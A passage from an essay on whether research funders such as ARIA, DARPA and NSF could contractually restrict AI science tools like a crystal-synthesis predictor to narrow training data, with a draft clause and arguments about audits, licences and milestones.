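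It is not established how the best general-purpose models of late 2026 compare with specialised tools on protein structures, crystal synthesis or drug toxicity. A fair test would compare the specialised tool, the general-purpose model alone, and the general-purpose model when allowed to run the specialised tool. The third is especially important because AI scientists already work this way, and ARIA allowed applicants to chain components together. Suppose the three get 85%, 60% and 86% of crystals right. The combination clearly owes its accuracy to the specialised tool, but a chemist who wants one system for everything will buy it, and the restricted tool will end up inside an unrestricted system.

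### A draft clause

A funder that wanted restriction could put it in the contract. For the crystal predictor, a clause might read:

1. **Task.** The system will accept a crystal structure and return the probability that a laboratory can make it. It will return nothing else.
2. **Training.** The team will train the system only on the structures and synthesis records listed in the annex. It will not start from a model trained on other material, or train the system to imitate one.
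3. **Data preparation.** The team may use a general-purpose model to copy measurements from papers into fixed fields. It will keep the originals and the copies.
4. **Audit.** An auditor whom the funder chooses may examine every training file and the system's internal representations. Before each go/no-go decision, the auditor will search for information about people or about the system itself and report the methods used.
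5. **Later use.** Anyone who receives the system agrees not to train it further on material outside the annex without telling the funder.
6. **Exceptions.** The team may ask the funder to relax a rule if it shows how much accuracy the rule costs. The funder will publish its answer.

Without the ban on imitation, a team could ask a general-purpose model to score a million crystals, train a small network on the scores and call the network specialised. The exception for data preparation is a compromise, because copying thousands of recipes out of papers by hand would take years, and numbers in fixed fields carry little information about people.

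The audit would work better for structured data such as crystal files than for free text, because a program can check that every crystal file contains only the expected fields. If the annex lists two million passages of text and the auditor reads 3,000 at random without finding a problem, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% break the rules, but almost 2,000 could still do so. Searching the finished model is even harder than checking the text.

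The rule on later use conflicts with open release, because permissive licences such as MIT and Apache let anyone modify software for almost any purpose. DARPA encourages expMath teams to use these licences, and it considers intellectual property when it scores proposals. A funder would have to choose between wide use and control, and I expect most would choose wide use for a crystal predictor. That would be reasonable, since someone who wants an AI that understands people would find it much easier to start from something other than a model of crystals.

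### Whether funders would keep it

Supporters of a clause can point out that the agencies already do most of what it requires. MATHBAC has a rule about training data, requires applicants to show that they meet it, and has an independent team evaluate the results. ARIA planned to visit each AI Scientist project in person to check that the AI was doing the work. NSF uses contracts that let it set its own terms, many of which it negotiates with each team, according to R&D World. None of these agencies would need a new law to add a page about training data.

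NSF's rules on foreign involvement are also evidence that funders will accept a restriction's drawbacks when they care about the reason for it. NSF loses some talent by excluding people and organisations with certain foreign ties, and it may ask for certificates of compliance every year. The exclusions apply whether or not they improve the science.

Opponents expect milestones to undermine the clause. If one team reaches 81% accuracy from a general-purpose model and another reaches 78% under the clause, a manager with an 80% target has to stop the restricted team or make an exception for it. She can avoid this by applying the clause to every team and setting the target accordingly, but her teams will still be compared with outside systems. Under MATHBAC's "living metric", evaluators compare each team with the newest version of the best available platform. If the platform scores 50 in month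 7 and 65 in month 16, a restricted team that improves from 55 to 63 over the same period goes from five points ahead to two points behind.

ARIA's decision to cancel its £18m strand only weakly supports the opponents' case, because the strand never involved a restriction on data. NSF's flexibility also has a drawback, since a team that can renegotiate its milestones when technology changes could ask to renegotiate the clause at the same time.

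The effect of a clause restricting data depends on the tool. The crystal predictor would probably lose little, because it lacks records of failed experiments, not general knowledge. An AI scientist could no longer read the literature, so the restriction would amount to a ban. A theorem prover would lose a great deal of skill for a small gain in safety, because Lean rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. A restriction might be more useful for the plain-language explanations that are also a goal of expMath, since a fluent explanation can mislead a mathematician about what the system has proved. But a system without human language couldn't write those explanations.

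Nobody appears to have tried such a clause, so the claim that funders would drop it is a prediction. A funder could test that prediction fairly cheaply by paying four teams $2m each, the MATHBAC limit, to build the same predictor, with two teams under the clause and two free to use anything. Four teams would reveal a large difference in accuracy but not a small one. The published exceptions would also show how soon the restricted teams asked for relief and whether the manager granted it.
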